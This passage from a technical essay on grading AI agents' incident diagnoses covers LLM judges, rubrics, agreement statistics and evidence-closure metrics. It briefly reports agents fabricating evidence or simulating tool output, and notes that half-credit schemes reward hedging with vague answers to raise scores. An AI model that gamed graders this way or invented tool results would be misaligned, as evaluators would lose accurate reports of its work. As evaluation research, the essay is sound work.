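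With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions instead of giving one overall rating. In *SREGym*, Clark and colleagues give the judge a reference description of the root cause, the agent's diagnosis, and nine yes-or-no questions in three groups. The separate answers show which part of a diagnosis failed.

In claim-by-claim entailment, the judge instead splits the report into claims and decides whether the reference supports, contradicts or does not mention each one. For the payments incident, the reference would support "payments containers ran out of memory" and contradict "checkout failed first". It might not mention "payments restarted six times", which could still be true, so the grader should check that claim against the telemetry before counting it as an error. Checking only the report's claims would miss omissions, so the judge also has to decide whether the report covers each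 fact in the reference.

A judge can also check the trajectory for a fixed list of reasoning failures, such as ignoring evidence that contradicts the diagnosis. This can expose a lucky guess, which the other designs may miss if they use only the final report. But an agent can avoid every failure on the list and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

A rubric is the best starting point when the fault is known, because the injection supplies part of the reference answer and each rubric item can pass or fail separately.

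### A rubric for the payments incident

| Part of the story | Question for the judge | Example of a "yes" | Example of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does the report say that someone lowered the payments service's memory limit at about 14:02? | "A configuration change at 14:02 cut the limit" | "Payments came under memory pressure" |
| Mechanism | Does it say that the containers reached the new limit and the system killed them? | "Containers hit the lower limit and died repeatedly" | "A memory leak filled the containers" |
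| Spread | Does it say that checkout timed out because payments did not answer? | "Checkout was waiting for payments" | "Checkout overloaded payments" |
| Impact | Does it describe the failed purchases without adding effects that the record does not show? | "Purchases began to fail at about 14:04" | "The whole shop went offline" |

The grader should quote the sentence it based each answer on so that a person can check it quickly. The answer is "no" whether a statement is missing or false, but the grader should record the two cases separately, because a false statement can lead an engineer to look in the wrong place.

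A plain average of the four items would give 50% to a report that got only the spread and impact right, even though it had not found the fault. The grader can prevent this by giving credit for spread and impact only when the trigger and mechanism are right.

The injection record covers only the trigger, so someone has to write the other three reference answers from the observed incident and allow for equivalent wording.

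### The failure list of Riddell and colleagues

Riddell and colleagues wanted to know how agents went wrong as well as how often. They read 30 outputs from various models and set-ups and listed the recurring errors, then revised the list over seven rounds. In each round, a person and a language model separately annotated 20 new outputs, and the researchers used the results to add failures, sharpen definitions and improve the judge's instructions. The last round led to only minor changes. The final list covers 16 failures and draws on 170 outputs.

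| Group | Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites data that do not exist |
| General | Temporal misordering | Blames an event that happened after its supposed effect |
| General | Spurious cause | Claims a causal link that neither the alerts nor the system map support |
| General | Insufficient evidence | Relies on evidence too weak or unspecific for the claim |
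| General | Anchoring | Settles on one hypothesis early and neglects alternatives |
| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as declaring a whole service down after one failed request |
| General | Contradiction | Makes statements that cannot all be true |
| Diagnostic | Metric misreading | Misunderstands what a metric or its direction means |
| Diagnostic | Confused origin | Blames the component that reported a symptom |
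| Diagnostic | Unjustified instance | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out |
| Diagnostic | Arbitrary selection | Picks evidence without a sensible order of priority |
| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts |
| Procedural | Simulated tool output | Makes up a tool's result and treats it as real |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Speculates at length instead of checking |
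| Procedural | Repetition | Repeats plans or reasoning without progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a number that affects the diagnosis |

GPT-5 then judged a sample of 3,073 of the 19,200 trajectories, about 100 for each combination of dataset, model and set-up. Riddell and colleagues chose a judge from outside the six models under test because models may rate their own output more highly. They instructed GPT-5 to review each hypothesis and then the whole trajectory. For every failure, it had to quote the agent's words, explain the problem and rate its severity from 1 to 5. It found an average of 4.6 failures per trajectory in the single-pass set-up, 4.8 in Plan-and-Execute and 5.1 in ReAct.

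The instructions told GPT-5 to mark only failures it was reasonably confident about, which probably lowered these counts. They also revealed the true cause, but warned GPT-5 not to mark a failure merely because the agent's answer was wrong. GPT-5 may still have looked harder for flaws in answers it knew were wrong, which would have exaggerated the link that Riddell and colleagues found between wrong answers and failures such as anchoring. Judging the same trajectories again without revealing the cause would test this, but their paper reports no such run.

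### What a kappa of 0.92 can show

To check the judge, two of the researchers reviewed 30 randomly chosen trajectories that GPT-5 had already annotated. They reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each passed the same share of reports as before but picked them at random. If both pass 90% of reports, they agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50. If both pass half the reports, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 91% gives a kappa of 0.82.

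In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators working independently agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 55%.

A kappa of 0.92 is very high, but Riddell and colleagues do not make clear whether it measures the two reviewers' agreement with each other or with GPT-5. If it measures only their agreement with each other, it shows that people can apply the list consistently, not that GPT-5 does.

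It is also unclear whether the reviewers could see GPT-5's labels as they worked. A reviewer who sees a label next to a supporting quotation may accept a borderline case that they would not have marked themselves. They can still catch false alarms by checking whether the quotation supports the label, but they are much less likely to notice failures that GPT-5 missed, because nothing points to them.

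The sample is also small, with 30 trajectories for 32 combinations of dataset, model and set-up. Arithmetic errors were rare in all conditions, so the sample may have contained hardly any, and the overall kappa is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 detects them.

### A test in which almost everything passed

Porbeck and colleagues collected human labels without showing participants the judges' verdicts. The explanations covered bugs that make a test fail in short pieces of code, a simpler task than diagnosing an incident across many services. GPT-5-mini wrote 24 explanations, three for each of eight defects. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, read a short description of the true cause and marked each explanation pass or fail on four criteria. Three judge models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) then each graded every explanation 12 times.

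The table averages results across the three judges. Agreement is the share of the 288 individual human labels for each criterion that a judge matched. The last column is the agreement a judge would reach by passing everything, which equals the participants' pass rate.

| Criterion | Passed by participants | Passed by judges | Agreement | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
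| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Helps the developer act | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. That is hard to accept because, as the last column shows, a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have agreed with the participants more often than the average judge did. Of the 12 combinations of judge and criterion, only GPT-5-mini on brevity did better than passing everything, and by less than half a percentage point. Grok passed every explanation on whether it helps the developer act, and its 90.3% agreement was the highest of the three judges on that criterion.

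Kappa, calculated from the published figures, is low, ranging from about −0.02 to 0.16 across the 12 combinations. For the causal chain, the criterion closest to grading an incident narrative, kappa is within 0.02 of zero for all three judges.

These low values do not prove the judges are poor, because the study contained almost nothing for them to reject. On all criteria except brevity, the average share of participants who sided with the majority equals the overall pass rate, which is possible only if each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half the participants. The participants were also unanimous about the causal chain for only four explanations, and about brevity for none.

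A second experiment by Porbeck and colleagues gives better evidence that the scores are informative. They added the explanations to the instructions of a model that had to repair the bug, and scored each explanation on the four criteria plus automatic checks of readability and references to the code. In the largest group of DeepSeek-V3.2 runs, 89.1% of repairs passed the test when the explanation was in the top quarter of scores, compared with 34.1% when it was in the bottom quarter. Without any explanation, 50.0% passed, so a poor explanation may be worse than none. Part of the difference may arise because some bugs are easier both to explain and to repair. The same model wrote the explanations, judged them and made the repairs.

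### A judge for explanations of known attacks

Computer security offers a closer parallel to injected faults, because researchers can carry out an attack and record each step. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on searching system logs for such attacks and explaining what they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated, from 1 to 5, how well a description of the known attack supported each explanation. It was instructed to raise the rating for genuine attack behaviour and lower it for contradictions or irrelevant harmless activity. This applies entailment to the whole explanation at once, so the rating does not identify which claim was wrong.

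Average ratings ranged from 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was a real attack to 4.64 for tracing an attacker's movement between machines. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts larger differences more heavily. Kappa was 0.409 between the two researchers and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus. In both comparisons, 93.3% of the ratings were within one point of each other. The judge's ratings averaged about 0.2 points lower than the human ones.

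The average difference of 0.2 points suggests that the judge was not generally lenient, but it can hide errors in individual ratings. A judge that rated 18 explanations one point too low and 12 one point too high would have the same average difference and get every rating wrong. Agreement within one point is also easy to reach when most ratings are high, since a judge that gave every explanation a 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The kappa of 0.409 is a more serious limitation, because it means that the two people shared only a loose standard for testing the judge.

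Anand and colleagues rated only explanations of real attacks that a model had found. The models also reported many attacks that never happened, and the check does not show whether the judge would reject explanations of those. Leaving out missed attacks can also inflate a model's score. Llama 4 Maverick scored a perfect 5.00 for its explanations of data theft, but it found only three of the seven thefts when it read the logs in a compact format. Gemini 2.5 Flash found all seven and scored 3.96.

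Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated its own explanations and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models scored below Llama on every task, so there is no obvious favouritism, but the comparison is rough because each model explained a different set of attacks.

### How to validate a judge

Validation should start with independent human labels. At least two engineers who know the system should apply the rubric without seeing the judge's verdicts, each other's labels or the name of the agent. The reports they label should not have been used to write the judge's instructions. If the engineers often disagree on an item, it needs rewriting before any model is tested on it. In the study by Seegers and colleagues, both experts knew how engineers had fixed each fault, yet one accepted a top-three explanation in four of the 12 cases and the other in nine, and two language-model judges did not resolve the difference.

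The test set also needs enough bad reports, which a random sample may not contain. The grader can make them by taking correct reports and changing one causal link in each:

- Replace the lowered memory limit with a memory leak, which should fail the mechanism item.
- Make checkout's overload the cause of the payments crashes, which should fail the spread item.
- Move the configuration change from payments to the cart service, which should fail the trigger item.

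Because the grader knows which item each change should affect, the test also shows whether the judge rejected a report for the right reason. The grader should reword the correct reports too, so that the judge can't identify the false ones from signs of editing.

Testing a judge on a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often it passes false reports. If it rejects all of 30 false reports, the true rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). If it rejects all of only five, the rate could be as high as 45%.

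Evaluators should then publish two error rates for the judge, the share of false causal stories it passes and the share of correct ones it fails, and break both down by fault type. If a judge is right about all 80 reports on container crashes but only half of 20 reports on network delay, its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it does no better than chance on network delay. This gap is plausible because network delay, unlike a crash, may leave no explicit clue.

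The error rates can also correct an agent's score. If the judge passes a share *s* of the agent's reports, wrongly passes a share *b* of false stories and wrongly fails a share *a* of correct ones, the estimated share of correct stories is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With *s* = 70%, *b* = 30% and *a* = 5%, the estimate is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the agent's reports as on the test set. An agent that writes unusually persuasive false stories would break this assumption.

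Repeat runs measure how much the verdict varies when the report stays the same. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which evaluates agents that interact with a simulated user, takes the majority verdict from several runs of a judge. In one set of tests, the kappa between these verdicts and a human rater was 0.84 to 0.92. A majority vote reduces random errors but cannot remove consistent errors. In the study by Porbeck and colleagues, DeepSeek and Grok each gave the same verdict on the causal chain in all 12 runs for 91.7% of explanations, while GPT-5-mini did so for only 37.5%. Yet none of the three agreed with the participants more than chance would predict.

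The judge should come from a different model family than the agent, and a second judge from another developer can show how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. Clark and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on 100 diagnoses with a domain expert's independent labels and with verdicts from GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They take the agreement between models as evidence that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge. But models from different developers can share a weakness, so the expert's labels are the stronger check. Evaluators should keep the labelled reports and have the judge grade them again whenever the judge model or its instructions change, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

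## Why do false but plausible explanations earn credit?

Suppose an agent in the payments incident has read only the alert and submits this diagnosis: "Checkout requests timed out because a problem in a backend dependency exhausted the connection pool and interrupted purchases." The agent has not found the lowered memory limit, but its diagnosis could earn credit in four ways. The diagnosis describes the symptom correctly. It repeats words from the incident ticket, which may also appear in the reference answer. "A problem in a backend dependency" is too general to be wrong. The exhausted connection pool is invented, but it sounds technical, and a judge may accept it without checking the record.

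### Credit for repeating the symptom

Repetition earns the most credit when a grader compares wording. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, of which 911 state a root cause. The incidents are real, so each reference answer is what the provider's engineers chose to publish, not a record of an injected fault. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, predicted each root cause from the incident's title and a condensed description, without telemetry. The researchers had removed sentences that gave the cause away.

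The main results rely on text-similarity metrics, two of which count shared words:

- **BLEU-4** takes the shares of the prediction's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares as a geometric mean and lowers the result if the prediction is shorter than the reference.
- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version is an F1 score, which here equals twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

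The top-ranked predictions scored low on both metrics, averaging 0 to 3.1 out of 100 on BLEU-4 and 8.2 to 16.5 on ROUGE-L, depending on the model and provider. GPT-4.1 did best overall.

One of the incidents shows how a wrong answer can score well. On 18 July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. According to the reference, a configuration change in the Global Service Load Balancer, which spreads requests across servers, had made the file-upload service inaccessible. The predicted cause was a failure of the upload feature, probably due to "the backend service, API, or database" behind it. The prediction identified the affected feature but not the configuration change.

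Tran and colleagues say that this prediction scored high on both metrics. They don't print its scores, but the two sentences are enough to calculate them. The longest series of words the sentences share in order is "file upload due to the service users files", which is eight words long. The prediction has 39 words and the reference has 23, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 8 / (39 + 23), or 26%. That is higher than any model's average. The correct answer "Someone misconfigured the load balancer" would get only 2 × 3 / (5 + 23), or 21%.

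The case is weaker for BLEU-4. The two sentences have no three-word sequence in common, so the basic formula gives zero. Software often replaces such zeros with small values, which would raise the score to roughly 2 to 4. That is still respectable compared with the models' averages.

Tran and colleagues attribute the high scores to how engineers write root causes. Many follow the pattern "A due to B", where A is the observed consequence and B is the cause. The incident summary usually mentions A, so a model can repeat it and earn credit for half the sentence without identifying B.

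Their sample report on a Gmail outage is an extreme case. The reference root cause has 53 words, and only the first 20 state the cause, a configuration change that affected how Gmail manages traffic. The rest describes delayed and rejected emails in almost the same words as the report's impact section. An answer that copied those two sentences from the impact section and named no cause would score 71% on ROUGE-L. The tested models saw a condensed text and could not simply copy, but the example shows that an answer can earn credit for describing symptoms when the reference answer includes them.

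Tran and colleagues also checked 375 predicted root causes by hand, from three models on 25 incidents from each of five providers. They judged 99 (26.4%) correct. GPT-4.1 got 34 of 125 right, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 33 and Qwen3-32B got 32. Yet GPT-4.1's average BLEU-4 score, which measures wording overlap with a reference answer, was about 30% higher than the DeepSeek model's across the five providers (1.90 against 1.45). A higher wording score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses.

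### Vague causes and unchecked details

Of the 99 correct predictions, only seven matched the reference precisely, while 90 lacked details. Some vague answers accurately reflect limited evidence. Nobody could have deduced a load-balancer change from a description of failed uploads, and "something behind the upload feature" may have been all the evidence supported. The grader has to decide how much credit to give such an answer.

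Two published grading schemes give half marks to an explanation that is right only in general terms. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 0.5 to an agent that names the right entity but describes the condition only as "configmap updated", when the true condition is that a particular setting in a particular configuration file changed. *BenchTrace* (2026), which tests diagnoses of failed AI-agent runs, gives one point out of two for the correct general area and zero for an answer too vague to be informative.

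Giving half marks for naming only the general area of a fault can encourage hedging. Suppose the agent is sure of the area, and a wrong specific cause scores zero. The vague answer then scores 0.5, which is more than a specific answer would score on average if the agent is less than 50% sure of the cause. An agent that thinks a lowered memory limit is 40% likely to be the cause would do better to write "payments had a configuration problem".

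A judge can also give credit for how coherent an explanation is. *JustDiag!* (2026) calculates its outcome score as 0.40 × correctness + 0.25 × evidence grounding + 0.25 × causal coherence + 0.10 × actionability. An explanation that names the wrong cause could therefore score up to 0.60, while a correct answer with no supporting explanation might score only 0.40. A careful judge may also mark down the evidence and coherence of a wrong explanation, but the formula does not require it.

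A false but plausible explanation can consist entirely of real events. *Causely*, the vendor study with a fault-free control, reports a run in which the coding agent Codex had to find the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the checkout logs and traced them to a restart of the product-catalogue pod 74 minutes earlier. It wrongly claimed that these events explained a current incident. Both were in the record, so a check of the quotations would have passed them.

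Some judge instructions make it easier to credit a false explanation. A prompt in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of reasoning from effects to causes, tells the judge to reject explanations that are too vague or merely restate the effect, but to accept any plausible mechanism and not insist on a specific reference wording. This suits the survey's task, in which the prompt supplies both the cause and the effect. But in an incident the cause is unknown, and many false causes have a plausible mechanism.

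### True reasons that do not help

Measuring how often judges accept plausible but bad explanations is hard, because someone has to know which explanations are good. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) avoids this problem by using seven sets of rules, drawn from software access control and US benefit programmes, for which a program can calculate the answer. Language models explained why the rules denied a request, and the program checked whether acting on the explanation could help.

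In one case, a family applies for public housing, but its assets exceed the limit and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. The model Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be rejected. Arunkumar V counts an explanation as valid only if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for.

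Three judge models each rated 2,800 explanations that 20 models had written of why requests were denied. A denial usually had several independent reasons. The judges gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, and overall quality.

The study uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare these ratings with the exact check. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that rates every valid explanation above every invalid one scores 1, and a judge that rates everything 4 scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

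| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The correctness ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, partly because many invalid explanations, like the one about assets, are true. But the judges had been asked whether each explanation cited a real reason, and their ratings predicted this poorly too, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56.

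Asking about the outcome worked very well with GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B but not with Qwen3.8-27B, and the exact check was needed to tell which judge to trust. The figures for overall quality are high partly because the judges rated quality right after the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, its AUROC on a smaller sample fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

This result applies only partly to incidents, because most test cases have one injected fault and repairing it is normally enough. Similarly, in the study's single-reason denials, whether an explanation from the smaller open models cited a true reason predicted its validity with an AUROC of 0.93. The problem in the housing example returns when two faults are active. If payments has both a low memory limit and a wrong port, a report that names only the limit is true, but raising the limit will not restore checkout.

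The correctness ratings hardly tracked the truth, which is the more worrying finding for single-fault cases. An incident judge may do better if it can compare the report with the recorded cause. The outcome question is harder for incidents, because written rules give a definite decision, while a running system's response depends on load, timing and automatic restarts. A repair can also work for the wrong reason. More memory would end the payments crashes if the limit were too low, but it would also hide a memory leak for a while. The outcome question should therefore supplement the comparison with the recorded cause.

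### Changing only the cause

A grader can test directly whether a judge notices the cause given in a report by changing only that cause. The altered and reworded reports described earlier for validating a judge can be used for this, provided that each altered version keeps the length, tone, structure and symptoms of the original. People who do not know which version is which should first confirm that only the altered one changes the cause. The judge then scores each version separately, and the grader counts how often the score falls when the cause is changed and how often it changes when the report is only reworded.

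The rewording is essential as a control. If a judge lowers the score for 90% of the explanations whose cause was changed, but also for 60% of those that were only reworded, it is mostly reacting to the edits.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of two-sided test to scientific claims. Seven judges assessed whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits made the claim broader or more confident, so the verdict should have changed, while others altered only format, tone or word order. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the surface edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict just 21% of the time. A judge tested only on surface edits could therefore look very reliable and still miss most changes in meaning.

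Judges of incident reports may do better than 31.9%, because blaming the wrong component is easier to notice than overstating a claim. The finding on hedges is more directly relevant, because an incident report can easily drop the "may" from "payments may have run out of memory."

Chen and colleagues also show why people must check the edits. Their software padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which were intended as harmless filler. In 67.4% of cases in the first batch, most annotators thought the padding had changed the meaning. Edits meant to do damage can also fail. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes edits designed to break papers' arguments. Annotators agreed that the edits had done so in 88% of cases, so a judge that ignores an edit in the other 12% has not made a mistake.

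The closest tests on diagnoses come from medicine. *DongYuan* (2026), a study of a model for digestive disorders, made two versions of expert-approved answers, one a paraphrase and the other just as fluent but with a key medical fact or relation altered. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the altered versions 38.3% lower on average, but only 29.7% lower when the altered advice was about treatments a patient should avoid. The paper calls the judge strongly sensitive, although the paper set its threshold for strong discrimination at a drop of more than 40%.

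An average drop in score also doesn't show how many errors the judge noticed. A 38% average drop could mean that every score fell by 38%, so the judge noticed every error, or that 38% of the scores fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, so it missed most of them. A cause-swapping test should therefore report the share of pairs in which the score fell and the share in which it fell below the pass mark.

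A judge's ability to detect errors depends on the information it is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into 416 records of AI agents working with patient files and compared each with its correct original. Six judges given only the final answer could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records as unsafe. When given the full record, they scored up to 0.75 at telling altered records from correct ones. Much of the improvement came from including the patient database's responses. MedGemma, a specialised medical judge, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses, so subject expertise does not guarantee a better judge.

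Judges also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step in a mathematical argument with a plausible but illogical one, and all three judges caught 79.8% of the changes. Such a step conflicts with the text around it, whereas a false account of an incident can be internally consistent. Omissions can be harder to notice than false statements. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), every judge undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. A test for incident reports should therefore include a version that describes the symptoms but leaves out the cause.

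### Which remedies help?

With a reference answer, a judge can check whether the report gives the recorded cause, not just whether it sounds plausible. The reference should contain the cause and mechanism but leave out the symptoms, or an answer can earn credit for matching them, as it would in the Gmail example. *CloudIR-Bench* had a reference for every graded prediction, and that was not enough. The grader also has to compare meaning rather than shared words.

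**Required specifics** make vague answers fail. The checklist that Clark and colleagues use has three equally weighted groups of questions, covering where the fault started, details such as the wrong port number, and the extent of the failure. The pass mark is seven-ninths, so a report that only describes the symptoms fails even if the description is perfect, because it earns at most the third of the score for extent. But if each group has three questions, a report could get two of the three about the fault's details wrong and still pass, so at least the question about the cause should be compulsory.

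**Checkable predictions** are the strongest remedy on a live test system. The report has to state what would happen if its diagnosis were right, and the grader tests that prediction. For the payments incident, a useful prediction is that memory use will level off once someone restores the old limit. If the cause were a leak, memory use would keep climbing.

Trying the repair is better than asking a judge whether it would work, though each trial takes time. Three smaller models were asked what the person should change, and Arunkumar V applied the exact changes they recommended. Even among explanations that had passed the validity check, the advice worked in only 59–64% of cases.

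Giving no credit for symptoms removes the reward for repeating the ticket, but it can also discard useful work. The mining-truck agents tested by Seegers and colleagues produced hypotheses about the cause of each failure and an event chain, a timeline of what happened around it. Both experts thought the event chain narrowed the search to at least the right area in eight of the 12 cases, including two in which neither accepted any hypothesis. A benchmark can publish a separate score for the event chain, so that engineers can see its value without a good timeline raising the score of a wrong diagnosis.

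## Did the investigation gather the evidence its answer needs?

A diagnosis report can name the right cause, quote real log lines and give an accurate account of how the failure happened even if the agent never confirmed the cause. In the payments incident, an agent could see the status "OOMKilled" and correctly guess that someone had lowered the memory limit without opening the payments configuration. The trajectory would show that the agent never checked the configuration, even if the report did not.

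### Milestones and alternative routes

Wang and colleagues arrange the observations their annotators recorded for each *Cloud-OpsBench* case in an evidence graph. Its nodes are milestones, the facts an investigation has to establish. A formula defines which combinations of milestones complete the diagnosis, so an agent can reach it in different ways. Links between milestones show which facts an agent should know before it looks for others. Each milestone has a list of observations that count towards it, defined by the tool, its arguments and, where necessary, what the response must contain. Some milestones need several observations together.

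The currency-service case from the first section has four milestones. Its selector demands the label "env=production", which the pods lack.

| Milestone | Fact to establish | Observations that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The currency service's address has no pods behind it | The empty list of endpoints |
| M2 | The selector requires "app=currencyservice" and "env=production" | A description of the Service, or its detailed listing |
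| M3 | The pods lack "env=production" | A pod listing with labels, or a description of the pod or its deployment |
| M4 | The selector and the pod labels disagree | The application's configuration file, which contains both |

The completion formula is

M1 and [M4 or (M2 and M3)].

An agent therefore has to see the symptom (M1) and then compare the selector with the labels. It can read both in one file (M4), or look up the selector (M2) and the labels (M3) separately, in either order. The selector alone is not enough, because a selector that requires "env=production" is normal if the pods carry that label.

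### Coverage, order and closure

Wang and colleagues calculate three scores from the graph.

**Milestone coverage** measures how much of the formula the agent completed. An established milestone scores 1 and a missing one scores 0. The score is the mean of parts joined by "and" and the highest of alternatives joined by "or". An agent that establishes M1 and M2 but not M3 or M4 scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 on the route that needs M2 and M3, and 0 on the M4 route. Averaging the higher of these with the 1 for M1 gives a coverage of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

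**Evidence closure** is all or nothing, so the agent that omitted M3 does not achieve it, even if its diagnosis is correct. The evidence closure rate is the share of investigations that satisfy the whole formula.

**Evidence-order consistency** uses the same calculation as coverage, but a milestone counts only if the agent obtained its evidence in the same tool call as its prerequisites or after them. An agent that looked too early can still earn the credit by repeating the query later.

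The next table applies these rules to five possible investigations of the currency-service case.

| Milestones, in the order established | Coverage | Order consistency | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| M1, M4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| M1, M2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| M1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| M2, M3, M1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

Coverage can overstate how well an agent investigated. In this case, an agent that only confirms the symptom scores 0.5. The order score is a weak guide to whether the answer is supported, since the facts in the last row prove the mismatch just as well as those in the first. Closure comes closest to measuring whether the agent had the evidence it needed.

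All three scores count a milestone as soon as a tool returns the fact, so they don't measure whether the agent noticed it.

### Right answers without the evidence, and the reverse

In the main experiments, GPT-5 gave the right component and fault type without closure (complete evidence) in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. Its joint accuracy was 68% on both systems, so 49% of its correct answers on OnlineBoutique and 43% on TrainTicket lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, often collected all the evidence it needed but gave the wrong answer.

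| Share of cases | GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | GPT-5, TrainTicket | Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, evidence complete | 35% | 33% | 39% | 21% |
| Correct, evidence incomplete | 33.1% | 9.2% | 29.4% | 3.9% |
| Wrong, evidence complete | 3.9% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 18.1% |
| Wrong, evidence incomplete | 28% | 36% | 30% | 57% |

The whole-number rows are approximate because they come from subtracting rounded scores. They show how much a ranking can depend on the evidence requirement. GPT-5 leads Qwen3-14B by 26 percentage points in joint accuracy on OnlineBoutique. If a benchmark gave credit only for correct answers that also had closure, the lead would be about two points.

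Longer investigations did not reliably gather the evidence they needed. GPT-5 averaged 5.6 steps on OnlineBoutique and hardly ever repeated a query, but it often stopped before the last necessary check. Qwen3-14B averaged 14.2 steps, and 26% of its tool calls were exact repeats. The smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 15.8 steps, repeated 45% of its calls, and reached closure in only 19% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also read a selection of wrong diagnoses from all eleven models, and these suggest how an agent can have the evidence and still misdiagnose the fault. Some agents saw an explicit error such as "manifest unknown", which means the requested version of a container image does not exist, and then checked unrelated resources. Others treated an empty list of pods as a lack of evidence when it was the symptom itself. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate types of error, so the examples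 do not show how common each type is.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Qwen3-14B in April 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. GLM-5.1 is newer, and in May 2026 Artificial Analysis listed it as the leading open-weight model on *ITBench-AA*. The comparison of a simple loop with Codex used GLM-5.1 as the fixed model, and Wang and colleagues also measured closure in that comparison.

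| GLM-5.1 | Joint accuracy | Closure rate | Tool calls per case | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, OnlineBoutique | 81% | 68% | 7.4 | 55,000 |
| Codex, OnlineBoutique | 86% | 83% | 11.9 | 126,000 |
| Simple loop, TrainTicket | 55% | 38% | 10.2 | 129,000 |
| Codex, TrainTicket | 67% | 81% | 16.9 | 205,000 |

On TrainTicket, closure rose from 38% under the simple loop to 81% under Codex, while accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. At least 17% of cases under the simple loop therefore had a correct answer without closure, and at least 14% under Codex had closure but a wrong answer. Collecting evidence was a large part of the problem under the simple loop, and interpreting it became more important under Codex. A closure rate therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs it. The experiment does not show which feature of Codex helped. Using more tokens is not enough,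 because OpenCode, another coding-agent program, used 361,000 tokens per TrainTicket case and reached 71% closure, compared with 81% for Codex.

### What the unclosed investigations lacked

If a trajectory has a correct answer without closure, the annotators might have overlooked a valid route. To check, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 such trajectories from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B.

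| Reason for the missing closure | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing it to its source | 73% |
| The agent guessed from evidence that could not rule out other causes | 22% |
| The agent took a valid route that the annotators had not listed | 5% |

The annotations caused few of the gaps. With a sample of 100, the true share of overlooked routes could be as high as about 11%. Even then, crediting those routes would raise GPT-5's 39% closure rate on OnlineBoutique by less than four points. However, the researchers were auditing their own benchmark, and deciding whether evidence "could not rule out other causes" takes judgement.

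### May an agent stop at a telling log line?

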